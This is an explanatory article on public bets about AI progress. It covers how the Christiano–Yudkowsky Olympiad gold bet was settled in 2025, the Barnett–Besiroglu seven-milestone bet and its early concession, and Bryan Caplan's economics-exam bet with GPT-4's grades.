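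Christiano explained how he would apply the limit of four and a half hours a day if a company published times for only some problems. He would assume that the AI had split its remaining time equally among the problems it had not yet solved. For example, if it solved problem 4 almost instantly, an equal split would leave two and a quarter hours for each of the other two problems that day. He would count a solution to one of them that took two hours, but not one that took three. If a company gave no times, would not clarify, and seemed to have used enormous computing power, he would assume that it had gone over the limit.

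A company could also unfairly improve its odds by trying many times. Christiano ruled out making a hundred attempts of four and a half hours each and reporting the best, but he allowed a system to divide its computing power among a hundred approaches within one attempt. A hundred different companies could each make an attempt, and any success would count. Before the contest, the computers had to exist and the company had to have chosen its software. He would give the benefit of the doubt to an attempt made within a week and become more suspicious after that.

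The longest argument was over the date. Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had written about the capability existing "by end of 2025", more than five months after the last contest before then. Solutions appear online within about a day, so most new models could have trained on them by December. One trader on Manifold repeatedly decided not to bet because a yes might depend on whether "two random people", a description others objected to, believed a company's assurance that it had removed the problems from its training data. He also noted that the market favoured yes, since either man could trigger that outcome alone. Austin confirmed this and said that the deadline would remain the end of 2025 unless Yudkowsky said otherwise.

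Another trader asked whether a new model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems if it had never seen them. Christiano answered that he would now judge only by the 2025 contest and expected Yudkowsky to agree. In his longer clarification he said that letting an AI attempt any past Olympiad was "obviously not what we had in mind" and would have deserved a much higher probability. This is less obvious from Yudkowsky's comment, which, as it stands on the forum, goes on to give a set of past Olympiad problems that the AI had not trained on as an example of how the capability might be shown. Christiano's post does not quote that part.

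Christiano said he would probably have given 10% to a version of the bet in which an AI could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. If Yudkowsky claimed victory on that basis, he said, "I don't love it but it's not crazy". With Christiano at 10% and Yudkowsky at 16%, Yudkowsky would have earned log₂(1.6), or about 0.68 bit, so the dispute over the date changed his score by about a third of a bit.

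Neither man had named an adjudicator. When a trader on Manifold asked Yudkowsky whether he would rule on difficult cases, he replied that he expected to work out the result with Christiano. The site also briefly ran a sweepstakes version of the market, but closed it because the resolution criteria were too loose. The note "resolved Dec 9, N/A" on some versions of the market's page apparently refers to that cancelled sweepstakes. The note was already on the page in January 2025, six months before the contest that decided the bet.

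### Gold in 2025

The contest took place on 15 and 16 July 2025 in Australia. On Saturday 19 July, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5 and scored 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold. Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model on Monday 21 July. Neither model solved problem 6. Both companies said their models had read the official problems and written proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits.

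DeepMind's result was verified more independently than OpenAI's. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its proofs, required them to agree on every score, and published the proofs. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that test conditions can turn a student who might miss bronze into a reliable gold medallist, for example if a team leader submits only the best of six students' solutions. He declined to comment on results whose method nobody had disclosed in advance. His warning is a good objection to comparing the models with schoolchildren or with each other, but it matters less to the bet, because Christiano had already decided that an AI could choose among its own drafts and that a company could grade its own work.

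The market's odds of gold were around 85% in January, later fell to 45%, and dropped to roughly 26% in the last days, with no news of anyone making an attempt. They rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. One commenter under Christiano's post thought the result did not yet meet the bet's standards but was "pretty close to 'EY wins'". According to a later comment there, the market had resolved to yes "with Paul confirming". Nobody seems to have quoted Christiano's exact words.

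Christiano's own terms required him to concede. Both announcements came within a week of the contest, and DeepMind's alone would have been enough. The argument over the end of 2025 did not matter, because the companies had apparently built the gold-winning systems before the contest. Christiano would have won under the Grand Challenge's original rules, which included the open-source requirement, because neither company had published its model.

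### Did the hardest-problem forecast hold?

Christiano's 4% forecast depends on the mathematical field of problems 3 and 6 each year. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rated the difficulty of the 2025 problems on a scale from 5 for the easiest Olympiad problems to about 50 for the hardest.

| Problem | 2024 field | Solved by DeepMind? | 2025 field | 2025 difficulty | Solved by OpenAI and DeepMind? |
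|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Yes | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Number theory | Yes | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Combinatorics | No | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Geometry | Yes | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Combinatorics | No | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Algebra | Yes | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

In 2024 problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, so problem 3 counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule. DeepMind's systems did not solve it, but they did solve problem 6, a functional equation, where the task is to find every function that satisfies a given condition. In 2022 Christiano had listed functional equations among the kinds of problem that might be easy for machines. Without the exception in his rule, which he had written more than two years before the contest, he would have had to rely on the time limit to defend his forecast.

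Problem 6 counted as the hardest problem in 2025 because it was combinatorics, and neither model solved it. No AI had come close in 2022 or 2023, so the event forecast at 4% did not happen in any of the four years.

Christiano gained no credit for this relative to Yudkowsky, who had not given a probability. Even if Yudkowsky had again doubled Christiano's number, to 8%, the failure to solve the hardest problem would have given Christiano only log₂(0.96/0.92), or about 0.06 bit, which is about a sixteenth of what he lost on the gold. The result is more interesting as a check on his reasoning, because he had said that machines would struggle most with hard combinatorics problems but might win gold anyway if the rest of the paper suited them. The former jury member who brought up the 2015 contest had described almost exactly what would happen, including the score of 35 points.

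### Did the contest reveal much?

Before the contest, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, warned in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* that AI had already done well enough in 2024 for some impressive-sounding results to add little to what was known. Three weeks after the contest, it argued in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that this had happened.

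An Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Chen rated five of the six 2025 problems at 25 or lower, which had happened only once before since 2000. He rated the sixth at 50, and only two others since 2000 had been as hard. The argument is that the models therefore showed only that their ability lay somewhere between medium and brutal, which is a very wide range.

AI had already reached the bottom of that range. In May 2025 Google announced that an earlier version of its model could solve a problem rated 30 from the American national contest. A Gemini model that was publicly available before the Olympiad solved problem 3, the hardest of the five, when testers gave it several tries. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 the year before. Epoch also read the new proofs and found few surprises. Problem 3 can be solved by trying obvious values, as both models did. On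 problem 1, a person can see at a glance that removing one side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle, but the models, which seem to have little spatial intuition, needed paragraphs of algebra to show it. Neither model found the right answer to problem 6.

Epoch AI did call the models reliable. Each had submitted one proof per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. A computer can't easily check a proof written in ordinary language, so their success suggested that language models can learn to meet standards that people recognise but find hard to write down.

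Some readers answered that the important advance was the method. AlphaProof was a specialised system working from hand-translated problems, whereas OpenAI said its entry was a general-purpose language model with very little training for the Olympiad. Outsiders had only OpenAI's word for this at the time, but if the claim was true, the techniques might work in other fields. The result had also surprised people inside OpenAI. Alex Wei, who led the work, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that when he joined the company he had thought gold in 2025 "really unlikely".

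Epoch's argument is convincing about the summer of 2025, but it barely changes how much credit the winner of the bet deserves. Epoch compares the winning models with those of a few months earlier, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts when the best language models could barely do school mathematics. Most of the progress that surprised Christiano had already happened before the contest began. His 8% forecast also allowed for an easy exam, since he had said in 2022 that a lucky year was the most likely route to gold.

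The argument weakens the larger updates that Christiano had promised. An easy exam makes gold more likely whether or not the world is heading for a hard takeoff, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1 than his 2.3. He had partly foreseen this in his condition about winning gold without solving the hardest problem. By his own terms, then, this evidence alone should have left him below 40% for powerful AI by 2040 and below 50% for a hard takeoff.

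### Where Christiano thought he had gone wrong

Christiano reflected on the forecast in most detail in his clarification on Manifold, written before he knew that he would lose. In 2021 he had first thought that gold by 2025 was totally out of reach. He raised his estimate within the same week after looking at actual problems and medal thresholds, though nothing had changed in AI. He called this a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own domain (he had been to the Olympiad himself in 2008). He also blamed selection, because Yudkowsky had searched many of his opinions for the one he disagreed with most, and such a search tends to find the other person's mistakes.

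Christiano thought that this bias, and a wish to stay consistent with his first statement, had probably kept his final number too low, but he didn't think they were the main explanation. Public progress in mathematical AI over the four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected, so most of the surprise was about AI itself. Progress at least that fast had about a 10% chance by his expectations, only slightly more than the 8% he gave to gold. A forecaster who gives 8% to many independent events should see about one in twelve of them happen, so one gold medal can't show whether Christiano's forecast was bad or unlucky.

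He had also misjudged which kind of system was most likely to win gold. He had mainly worried that a more traditional theorem prover, such as OpenAI's earlier system gpt-f, would do it in a year when 28 points were enough. AlphaProof came close in 2024. The systems that made him lose the bet a year later were language models, and they needed 35 points for gold.

Neither man seems to have published what he learned from the gold medal, so it is unclear whether Christiano made the changes he promised in 2022.

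## What happened when two forecasters bet against a list of milestones?

In April 2022, two months after Christiano wrote up the Olympiad bet, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered a cash bet on seven milestones, including Olympiad gold. Both studied trends in AI and later worked at Epoch AI. They made the offer on LessWrong, a forum where many people expected powerful AI soon. They were willing to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of the seven would happen by the deadline.

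The two forecasters were answering *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*, a post that had just appeared on the same forum. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund a good deal of research on AI risk.) After reading a week's worth of new papers, the post's author saw a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous in three to seven years, and wanted the movement to start persuading AI researchers to support limits on computing power. By 10 April the author had retracted the call for an alarm as rash, but not the estimate of when roughly human-level AI might arrive.

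### Seven milestones and two deadlines

Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed these events (AGI is artificial general intelligence):

- A model scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, from virology to law.
- A laboratory trains a single model with more than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices.
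- A model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator or running code.
- A model solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt.
- An AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, by Christiano's criteria.
- A robot handles the dishes from start to finish, including emptying an ordinary dishwasher and stacking a cabinet. It makes errors in under 1% of tests and takes less than 120% of the average human time.
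- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

The resolution criteria were more careful than those of most bets between forum users, though some were odd. If the parties disagreed about whether a robot qualified, they would email the first author of the paper or video to ask. Only a document from Tesla could settle the driving milestone, and it had to count mistakes that a human driver had prevented. One reader asked why a success by Waymo or Aurora, two other self-driving companies, should not count. The terms also excluded any benchmark result from a model that had trained on the test questions.

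Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds up to 1 January 2026, or 3:1 in their own favour up to 1 January 2030. A reader, Tomás B., took the earlier date and staked $500 to win $500. Nathan Helm-Burger, a machine learning engineer who moved into AI safety research, took the later one and staked $1,500 to win $500. To break even, Tomás B. needed a 50% chance that two or more milestones would be met, and Helm-Burger needed a 75% chance. One commenter thought the 2030 odds implied 25%, but that was the chance of winning that Barnett and Besiroglu needed. A third reader believed for almost a year that he had also accepted the bet, until Barnett told him they had never finalised it.

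### Did the odds contradict the post?

A commenter objected that the offer did not contradict the claim it was meant to answer. Someone who gives the post's scenario a 30% chance has no obvious reason to take a bet that requires a probability of 50% or 75%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so the author should have thought them much more likely than 30%. The commenter agreed that they were more likely, but thought 70% or more was a big jump.

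The answer depends on how likely the milestones would be if the post were wrong. Suppose a reader gives the scenario a 30% chance and is certain that it would bring at least two milestones in time. To reach 50% overall, she must give at least two milestones about a 29% chance across all other scenarios, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.29 ≈ 0.5. To reach 75%, she must give them about a 64% chance. She could easily agree with the post and still refuse the 2030 bet. Refusing the even-money bet would be a little harder to explain, but it would also be consistent with agreeing.

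Other readers thought the offer suggested that Barnett and Besiroglu had short timelines too, since they gave such impressive achievements nearly even odds within four years. Barnett answered that he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and transforming the economy. He had chosen mostly benchmarks because people should expect AI to do well on them before AGI, whether they expected a fast or a slow takeoff. Both camps could therefore accept the terms, but the result would reveal little about takeoff.

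He said he would be "genuinely baffled" by anyone who thought AGI could be imminent while machines still couldn't drive well, wash dishes or solve mathematics word problems. The original poster replied that driving and handling objects require excellent models of the physical world, whereas an AI could become dangerous mainly by being extremely good at writing software. The poster thought only two of the seven milestones, MMLU and APPS, were likely to be met in the scenario the post described, though the two mathematics milestones were plausible.

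Several readers also complained that the offer gave no argument for long timelines, and that people were upvoting it as if it did. Barnett said that he and Besiroglu had intended "a bet, and only a bet". Writing out one's reasons properly can take many hours, so fewer people would bet if every bet had to come with an argument. This is a reasonable defence of the offer, but the post had also called the rival claim "strongly overstated", and readers could fairly ask why. At a moderator's suggestion, Barnett changed the title to one that described only the bet.

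Few people took the bet, but this is weak evidence that people with short timelines did not really believe in them, a possibility one reader later raised. The $1,000 was soon committed, and at least one person who wanted to bet was too late. The 2030 bet was also a poor investment. Helm-Burger would earn 33% over nearly eight years, or less than 4% a year, even if he was sure to win. Some readers added that money would be worth little to them if AI was about to transform or end the world. Barnett and Besiroglu had offered to replace the long bet with a series of two-year contracts, which only partly answered this.

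### The arithmetic of lists

A list of unlikely events can easily produce two. Suppose each of the seven milestones has a 25% chance of happening by the deadline, and they are independent. The probability of two or more is

1 − 0.75⁷ − 7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶ ≈ 0.555,

or about 55%. A forecaster who thinks every item on the list is three times as likely to fail as to happen should therefore refuse to bet at even odds that no more than one will happen. If the milestones are independent and equally likely, the forecaster needs to put each one below about 23% to expect a profit on the 2026 bet, and below about 34% on the 2030 bet.

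If the milestones were perfectly correlated, either all seven would happen or none would, and the chance of two or more would be only 25%. They were probably partly correlated, because larger models and bigger budgets would tend to raise scores on MMLU, MATH and APPS together.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that AI progress is fast. Each milestone has a 70% chance if it is and a 10% chance if it isn't. Each milestone still has a 25% chance overall, but the probability of two or more is now about 36%. Under these assumptions, Barnett and Besiroglu should have been happy to bet at even odds, but they should have been unhappy to if the milestones were independent, even with the same 25% chance for each.

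The common factor also makes the result more informative. In this model, at least two milestones are almost certain to be met if progress is fast and have a 15% chance of being met if it is slow, a likelihood ratio of nearly 7. Seeing at least two met would therefore raise the probability of fast progress from 25% to about 69%. If the milestones shared no common factor, the same result would not be evidence about progress in general.

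The real list probably had more than one common factor. A better language model may help with virology questions and programming problems without making a robot any faster at handling plates. Barnett and Besiroglu would lose if just two milestones were met, so they needed progress to be slow in nearly every area on the list.

### From 50% to a concession

When he took the 2030 bet, Barnett said he expected to lose it. He needed a 25% chance of winning to break even, and thought his chance was somewhat better.

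In mid-2022 Google announced Minerva, a language model trained for mathematics, which scored 50.3% on MATH. Forecasters on the site Hypermind, who were paid according to their accuracy, had collectively predicted 12.7% for that summer. *AI forecasting one year in* reports that the result was even further outside the forecast of Eli Lifland, who had a strong general record.

Barnett downloaded the dataset and read the problems himself. Until then he had relied on descriptions by other people, including the benchmark's creators, and on examples chosen by bloggers. Many of the problems were routine, and some were simple enough for an ordinary algebra program to solve. The earlier record of 6.9%, which had made the benchmark look hard, came from a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. He concluded that MATH was surprisingly easy, rather than that language models were surprisingly good at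 mathematics. Mostly for this reason, he cut his estimated chance of winning to 50% by 2026 and 25% by 2030, which were the break-even probabilities of the two bets. He moved his median date for AGI forward by only a few years.

An opponent in the thread thought this was too small a change. He argued that if nobody had tested a larger model, much of the ability had been there all along, and Barnett should recognise that existing models were better than he had thought. He offered a second bet with something else in place of MATH. Barnett declined because he did not want to be careless again and did not know of a good replacement.

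By November 2022 he thought he would probably lose. When GPT-4 came out the following March and averaged 86.4% on MMLU, people began to tell him the bet was over, but he doubted that the model had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. Someone else pointed to a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer, and he explained that the milestone concerned the cost of one training run, not the price of the machine. He did "not look forward" to years of people declaring victory early, though he thought that if he won now, it would probably be on a technicality.

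Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, nearly three years before the earlier deadline. He did not ask Besiroglu to do the same, but Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. One of the winners accepted the money to buy equipment for his safety research, but reserved the right to return it if AI progress turned out unexpectedly slow. He later confirmed that Barnett and Besiroglu had both paid.

When Barnett conceded, he did not think he had already lost, but he expected to. Conceding early was generous, and it also answered a critic who had warned that the loser of a long bet would learn from it only when it was dangerously late. The drawback was that nobody had to establish which milestones had been met. Manifold's market on the question, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, continued to trade, and in early 2025 its price still implied an 8% chance that they had been right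 about 2026.

### What Barnett thought he had got wrong

Barnett explained on Manifold that his timelines had been too long and that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. In a longer retrospective posted under the original offer, he went through the milestones one by one and called the bet "really bad in hindsight", even for someone with fairly long timelines.

He had not extrapolated trends that were already visible. MMLU scores were on course to pass 90% within a few years. The computing power used for training had been doubling every six months, and another three and a half years at that rate would multiply it by 128. If prices stayed the same, an $8 million training run in 2022 would grow into a $1 billion one.

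Barnett had also misjudged what some of the scores meant. With four options per question, a model can get 25% on MMLU by guessing, so it needs to know only about 73% of the answers to score 80%. A reader objected that ordinary people average about 35% on the exam, which makes 80% in every subject look rather impressive. Barnett had also missed that incorrect programs could pass all the tests for an APPS problem, as DeepMind's work on its programming system AlphaCode had shown. He estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems needed little mathematical insight, and suspected that Christiano had exaggerated the difficulty of Olympiad gold.

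He could not reconstruct his reasoning about Tesla. He had wanted a standard close to human driving, but most people drive well over 100,000 miles in their lives, and he had not worked out how many serious mistakes they make. The robot was the only milestone he still thought he and Besiroglu had been right about.

### How far his timelines moved

In *Updating my AI timelines*, posted in December 2022, Barnett gave a median of 2047 for the arrival of transformative AI, down from around 2070, and about 2035 as the most likely time. He defined its arrival as the first year in which world output grows more than 30% above its previous peak or an event of similar importance occurs.

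He hardly mentioned the milestones among his reasons. Using ChatGPT had convinced him that language models could sustain a long chain of reasoning more easily than he had thought, though he said this mostly corrected his ignorance of what existing models could do. He had also built a forecasting model whose median was 2037, and he now took more seriously the chance that AI would speed up AI research and that companies would spend $10 billion or more on training. He reduced the delay he expected from regulation from about 20 years to between 3 and 10. Almost everyone else's timelines were getting shorter too, and he gave that some weight after allowing for a bandwagon effect.

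After Barnett conceded, a reader told him that the rational response was to accept the hypothesis he had bet against, which would mean extremely dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. He refused. He had moved his date for AI that does very well on college exams from about 2030 to 2025, but he considered a radical change in human life a separate question, since regulation or war could delay it for a long time even if the software was impressive.

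He was right to refuse the inference. Suppose the two milestones were certain if the post's scenario was true and 60% likely if it was false. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.6, or about 1.7, so a reader who started at 30% should move to about 42%, and one who started at 5% should move only to about 8%. The bet could have badly damaged the short-timelines view if nothing had happened by 2030, but it could never have supported that view nearly as strongly, because the milestones were likely even if the view was wrong.

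Still, a commenter under *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* wrote three years later that the post had been right and that those who disagreed "lost their bets". They did lose, but the bets were on milestones that Barnett had always distinguished from dangerous AI. The post's forecast window runs until April 2029, and the post gives no criteria for what would count as extremely dangerous.

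Helm-Burger later made a far bolder offer in *A bet for Samo Burja*, after Burja said on a podcast that AGI might take 20 to 50 years. He offered to risk $1,000 to win $100 that it would arrive within five. At those odds, he would break even on average if AGI had a 91% chance of arriving in time. Helm-Burger explained that he could not afford a large stake because he had left a well-paid job to work on AI safety, and that he chose the odds to make a small bet interesting.

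### Where the seven milestones stand

In 2025 another reader of the retracted post noticed that all the benchmark and mathematics milestones on the list had been met, while the two "real world" ones, the robot and the Tesla, had not. Some entries are less certain than that summary suggests.

| Milestone | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| MMLU, above 80% in every subject | Doubtful on the exact terms, because of errors in the exam |
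| Training run of 10^30 operations or $1 billion | Unconfirmed |
| MATH, above 90% | Fallen by 2025 |
| APPS, above 80% | Fallen by 2025, according to the same reader, who gave no score |
| Olympiad gold | Fallen in July 2025 |
| Dishwashing robot | Standing in 2025, later status unconfirmed |
| Tesla, 100,000 miles per major mistake | Standing in 2025, later status unconfirmed |

The problem with MMLU is its answer key. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had experts recheck 100 questions from each subject and found errors in 57% of the virology questions. For about a third of the virology questions, the key gave the wrong answer, so a model that knew virology perfectly would score below 70%. It could pass 80% only by reproducing the key's mistakes, perhaps because it had memorised the exam, which the terms of the bet treated as cheating. Leading models in 2024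 scored about 60% on the original virology questions and about 90% on the sound ones. *Are We Done with MMLU?* also reports that none of these models reached 80% in college chemistry or professional law, even with the faulty questions removed.

Models have improved a great deal since then. Vals AI's *MMLU Pro* (2026) reports a top score of 92.38% on a harder successor to the exam. The company has stopped running this test on new models because scores no longer distinguish them. A model with a high average could still be weak in one subject, but current models probably have the ability Barnett and Besiroglu had in mind, whatever the models would score against the faulty answer key.

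Readers also disagreed about whether models had seen the MATH problems in training. One cited a 2024 paper as significant evidence that they had. Another replied that changing the numbers in a problem can make it harder for people too, and that models from the leading companies had shown little sign of memorisation on a similar set of new problems. If the MATH results are valid, that milestone and Olympiad gold alone would have lost Barnett and Besiroglu the 2026 bet at the deadline.

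Whether the two physical milestones are met depends partly on what people choose to publish. A company could build a good dishwashing robot and release only a flattering video, which would not count without a failure rate. Tesla might never publish the figures that the bet required. The milestones may be unmet because the technology isn't good enough, but the lack of qualifying published results is weaker evidence of this than a failed test would be.

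As far as it goes, the split supports the original post over Barnett in their 2022 disagreement. The post argued that software skills could advance much faster than driving and handling dishes, while Barnett was baffled that anyone expected AGI without all three. He had treated the milestones as steps towards the same thing, but the mathematics milestone turned out to be much closer than the kitchen one. However, the post's explanation does not show that AI can become extremely dangerous without those physical skills, and the bet did not test that.

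The split better supports Barnett's other claim, that high scores can come long before AI changes ordinary life. The gap also appears among tasks done on a computer. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) describes how models that had learned to reason became much better at mathematics and programming but still could not book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee of an AI company lengthened his timelines as a result. 80,000 Hours adds that by January 2026 many people thought this was changing, as new models and tools could work more independently.

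Barnett and Besiroglu earned nothing for being right about the robot, because any two milestones were enough for them to lose the bet. Separate bets on each milestone would have shown which parts of their view were wrong. The forecasts readers left under the offer show how this could have been useful. One reader, who worked with robots, expected almost none of the milestones even by 2030. He was wrong about the mathematics, but the robot milestone, in his own field, had not been met by 2025. Another reader expected all seven by 2024 and would have won the same $500 as someone who expected exactly two.

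## What did Bryan Caplan's bets on exams and economic growth test?

In January 2023, Barnett bet Bryan Caplan that an AI would soon get A's on Caplan's economics exams. Barnett had earlier bet against rapid AI progress, and he conceded that bet in March.

Caplan's friends were giddy about ChatGPT, and Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan tested this by giving ChatGPT his 2022 midterm in labour economics. In *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* (2023), he wrote that he had predicted a C-, the grade he normally gives students who repeat relevant slogans without understanding much. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, and Caplan was only a little impressed. His reaction surprised Barnett, who recalled in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that ten years earlier a computer could rarely even answer such a question coherently.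 The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared Caplan to someone who dismisses a chess-playing horse because it wins only three games out of ten.

### The terms of the exam bet

Caplan published the terms in *AI Bet!*. By 30 January 2029 he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, which gets one attempt at each. He will grade its answers on the same scale as his students'. If it gets at least an A- on five of the six, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise Barnett owes him $500.

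Barnett paid his $500 immediately. If he wins, Caplan will presumably return it and add another $500. At 4% interest, Barnett's money would have grown to about $633 in six years, so he is giving up $633 for a chance at $1,000. That raises his break-even probability from 50% to about 63%. Caplan wrote that they had already adjusted the terms for expected inflation, but did not explain how. Barnett also bears the risk that either man dies or becomes incapacitated and cannot comply, in which case Caplan's heirs keep the money.

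Barnett can appeal against a flawed exam or unfair grading to Tabarrok, or to another economist both bettors accept. The adjudicator can only exclude the exam and replace it with Caplan's next most recent midterm, not raise the grade. If he excludes more than four exams, the bet is off and Barnett gets his money back.

### The base-rate argument

Caplan based his case against AI almost entirely on general claims about new technologies and how people judge them. He estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he thought the excitement about AI looked like "mass hysteria". He also cited psychologist Daniel Kahneman's maxim that people overrate the importance of whatever they have in mind.

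A reader objected that anyone who reasons this way will always predict failure, be right 95% of the time, and miss every transformative technology until it is too obvious to ignore. Another answered that a base rate is only a starting point. If 95% of technologies disappoint, a new one starts with 1:19 odds of success, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19 would make the odds even. The two could then argue about whether the progress of the previous few years was evidence that strong.

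But Caplan's base rate was for a different kind of success than doing well on exams. Technologies often disappoint because they cost too much or people are slow to adopt them, and neither problem would stop an AI from doing well on an exam. An AI could get straight A's and still have little economic effect, so Caplan had no good reason to be 95% confident of winning.

His actual expectations seem to have been less dismissive than his argument. He later wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in three years, and a "50/50 A/B mix by 2029". If an AI has a 50% chance of an A on each of six independent exams, its chance of at least five A's is

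(6 + 1) / 2⁶ = 7/64 ≈ 11%.

Caplan could therefore expect AI to become a good economics student and still be happy to bet at even odds. But the exam results are probably correlated, because the same AI takes all six exams and the same professor writes and grades them. If they were perfectly correlated, the chance of at least five A's would be 50%.

### Two A's within three months

When GPT-4 came out in March, Barnett gave it the labour economics exam and tried to imitate Caplan's "nitpicky" grading. He scored it at 66 points, above the 60 required for an A. Caplan then graded a different set of GPT-4's answers, collected by a reader named Collin Gray, and gave them 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me".

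Two of the questions asked what the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had argued in passages from the course reading, and GPT-4 got full marks on both. A reader suspected that such questions favour a machine with an enormous memory. He replaced those two scores with GPT-4's average on the other true-or-false questions, which lowered its total to 63.5, still just enough for an A.

Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had trained on his January post and was repeating his answers. Friends assured him that it had no new training data, but he decided to check. He had just written a midterm for a new course on public policy, for which he had set no earlier exams. With Gray's help he gave the midterm to GPT-4, which scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. Caplan wrote "This is the real deal" in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, published on 3 April.

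GPT-4 could not have memorised the answers to Caplan's exam, because the exam had never been online. Its training data probably included some of his other work, and one question was about his essay on unpaid internships. But Caplan expected his students to know the essay too, so this was hardly an unfair advantage.

### Has Caplan lost?

Neither A counted towards the bet, which depends on Caplan's six most recent midterms at the time of the test. He declined to concede in March 2023 because he saw a 10–15% chance of winning "via luck", and he noted that inflation was eroding the value of what he might have to repay. His estimate was about right for an AI that gets an A on nine exams out of ten. If the exams are independent, such an AI has an 89% chance of getting an A on at least five of the six.

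By July, Caplan had written in *Explosive Growth Bet* that Barnett "seems likely to beat me". Traders on Manifold have put Caplan's chance of winning at 7%, according to the related markets listed beside *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*. As of October 2026, neither man appears to have announced a test, a payment or a concession. Caplan's "Bettor's Oath", which Metaculus reproduces, commits him to admit defeat and pay promptly when he loses, but it doesn't require him to concede early, as Barnett had done with his own bet. Models have improved so much since GPT-4 that Caplan's best chance of winning is probably an unusual set of exams.

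In The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), Caplan said that GPT-4 had "advanced way more quickly than I expected" and that its economic effects would be bigger and come sooner than he had thought. But he had expected so little that the effects could be "10 times as big" and "still not be huge". For example, if he had expected AI to add 0.01 percentage points to annual growth, a tenfold increase would bring that to only 0.1. He said that telephones took about 80 years to provide reliable calls to Europe, and that electricity and the internet also spread slowly.

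Caplan had stopped using his base rate to predict what AI could do, but he still used it to predict how quickly the economy would change. The exams did not test his claim about the economy, so it was fair for him to keep that claim, which was the most important part of his argument.

### What does one professor's exam measure?

In the same week that Caplan announced GPT-4's top score, Landsburg, who teaches at the University of Rochester, reported in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023) that it had scored 4 out of 90 on an economics exam. He had taken the exam's nine questions from recent finals in a second-year course, and a reader submitted them to GPT-4 after the older ChatGPT scored zero. Landsburg wrote in The Big Questions' *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023) that he had expected ChatGPT to get at least a few things right.

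In one exam question, a monopolist sells apples, a competitive industry sells pears, and the two fruits sell for the same price. If you like them equally and care about the good of society, which should you buy? GPT-4 recommended the pear, reasoning that competitive markets are efficient. The right answer is the apple. A monopolist charges more than an extra apple costs to produce, while competition brings the price of a pear down to its production cost. Since the prices are equal, the apple must cost less to produce.

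In another question, 100 identical people wait in line for price-controlled raspberries. The government gives each of them a coffee that costs $1 to provide and is worth 75 cents to them. GPT-4 subtracted $75 from $100 and put the social cost at $25. Landsburg's answer was $100, because free coffee attracts more people to the line until the extra waiting cancels out the benefit. GPT-4 used relevant vocabulary in both answers but missed the reasoning step needed to solve each question.

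Caplan's questions also required some reasoning. He asked whether licensing car mechanics would "definitely" raise their wages if it didn't improve their work, and GPT-4 incorrectly answered no. A reader found that GPT-4 answered correctly when he changed "definitely" to "almost certainly". Its score of 3 out of 10 may therefore understate how well it could apply supply and demand, and partly reflect too much caution about the word "definitely".

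Part of the gap between the two results came from the grading. Caplan gave partial credit for incomplete answers, and 50 points out of 90 earned an A on his public policy exam. Landsburg gave GPT-4 nothing for correctly calculating an amusement park's profit, because students should be able to do that before they take his course. Landsburg also made mistakes of his own in a question about a grocery monopoly. He left out a condition and miscalculated a price, a kind of mistake for which he never penalises students, and answered that four of the twenty families would leave town. Under the equations he gave GPT-4, all twenty would leave, because the monopoly would cost each family about $45 a month and none valued a home there at more than $25. GPT-4 still deserved a low mark, because it had assumed that the monopoly would keep charging the competitive price.

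One of Landsburg's readers gave the exam to Google's Bard, which did better on some questions but probably not well enough to pass. Nobody seems to have published a score for a newer model. A high score now would be hard to interpret because the questions and answers have been online since 2023.

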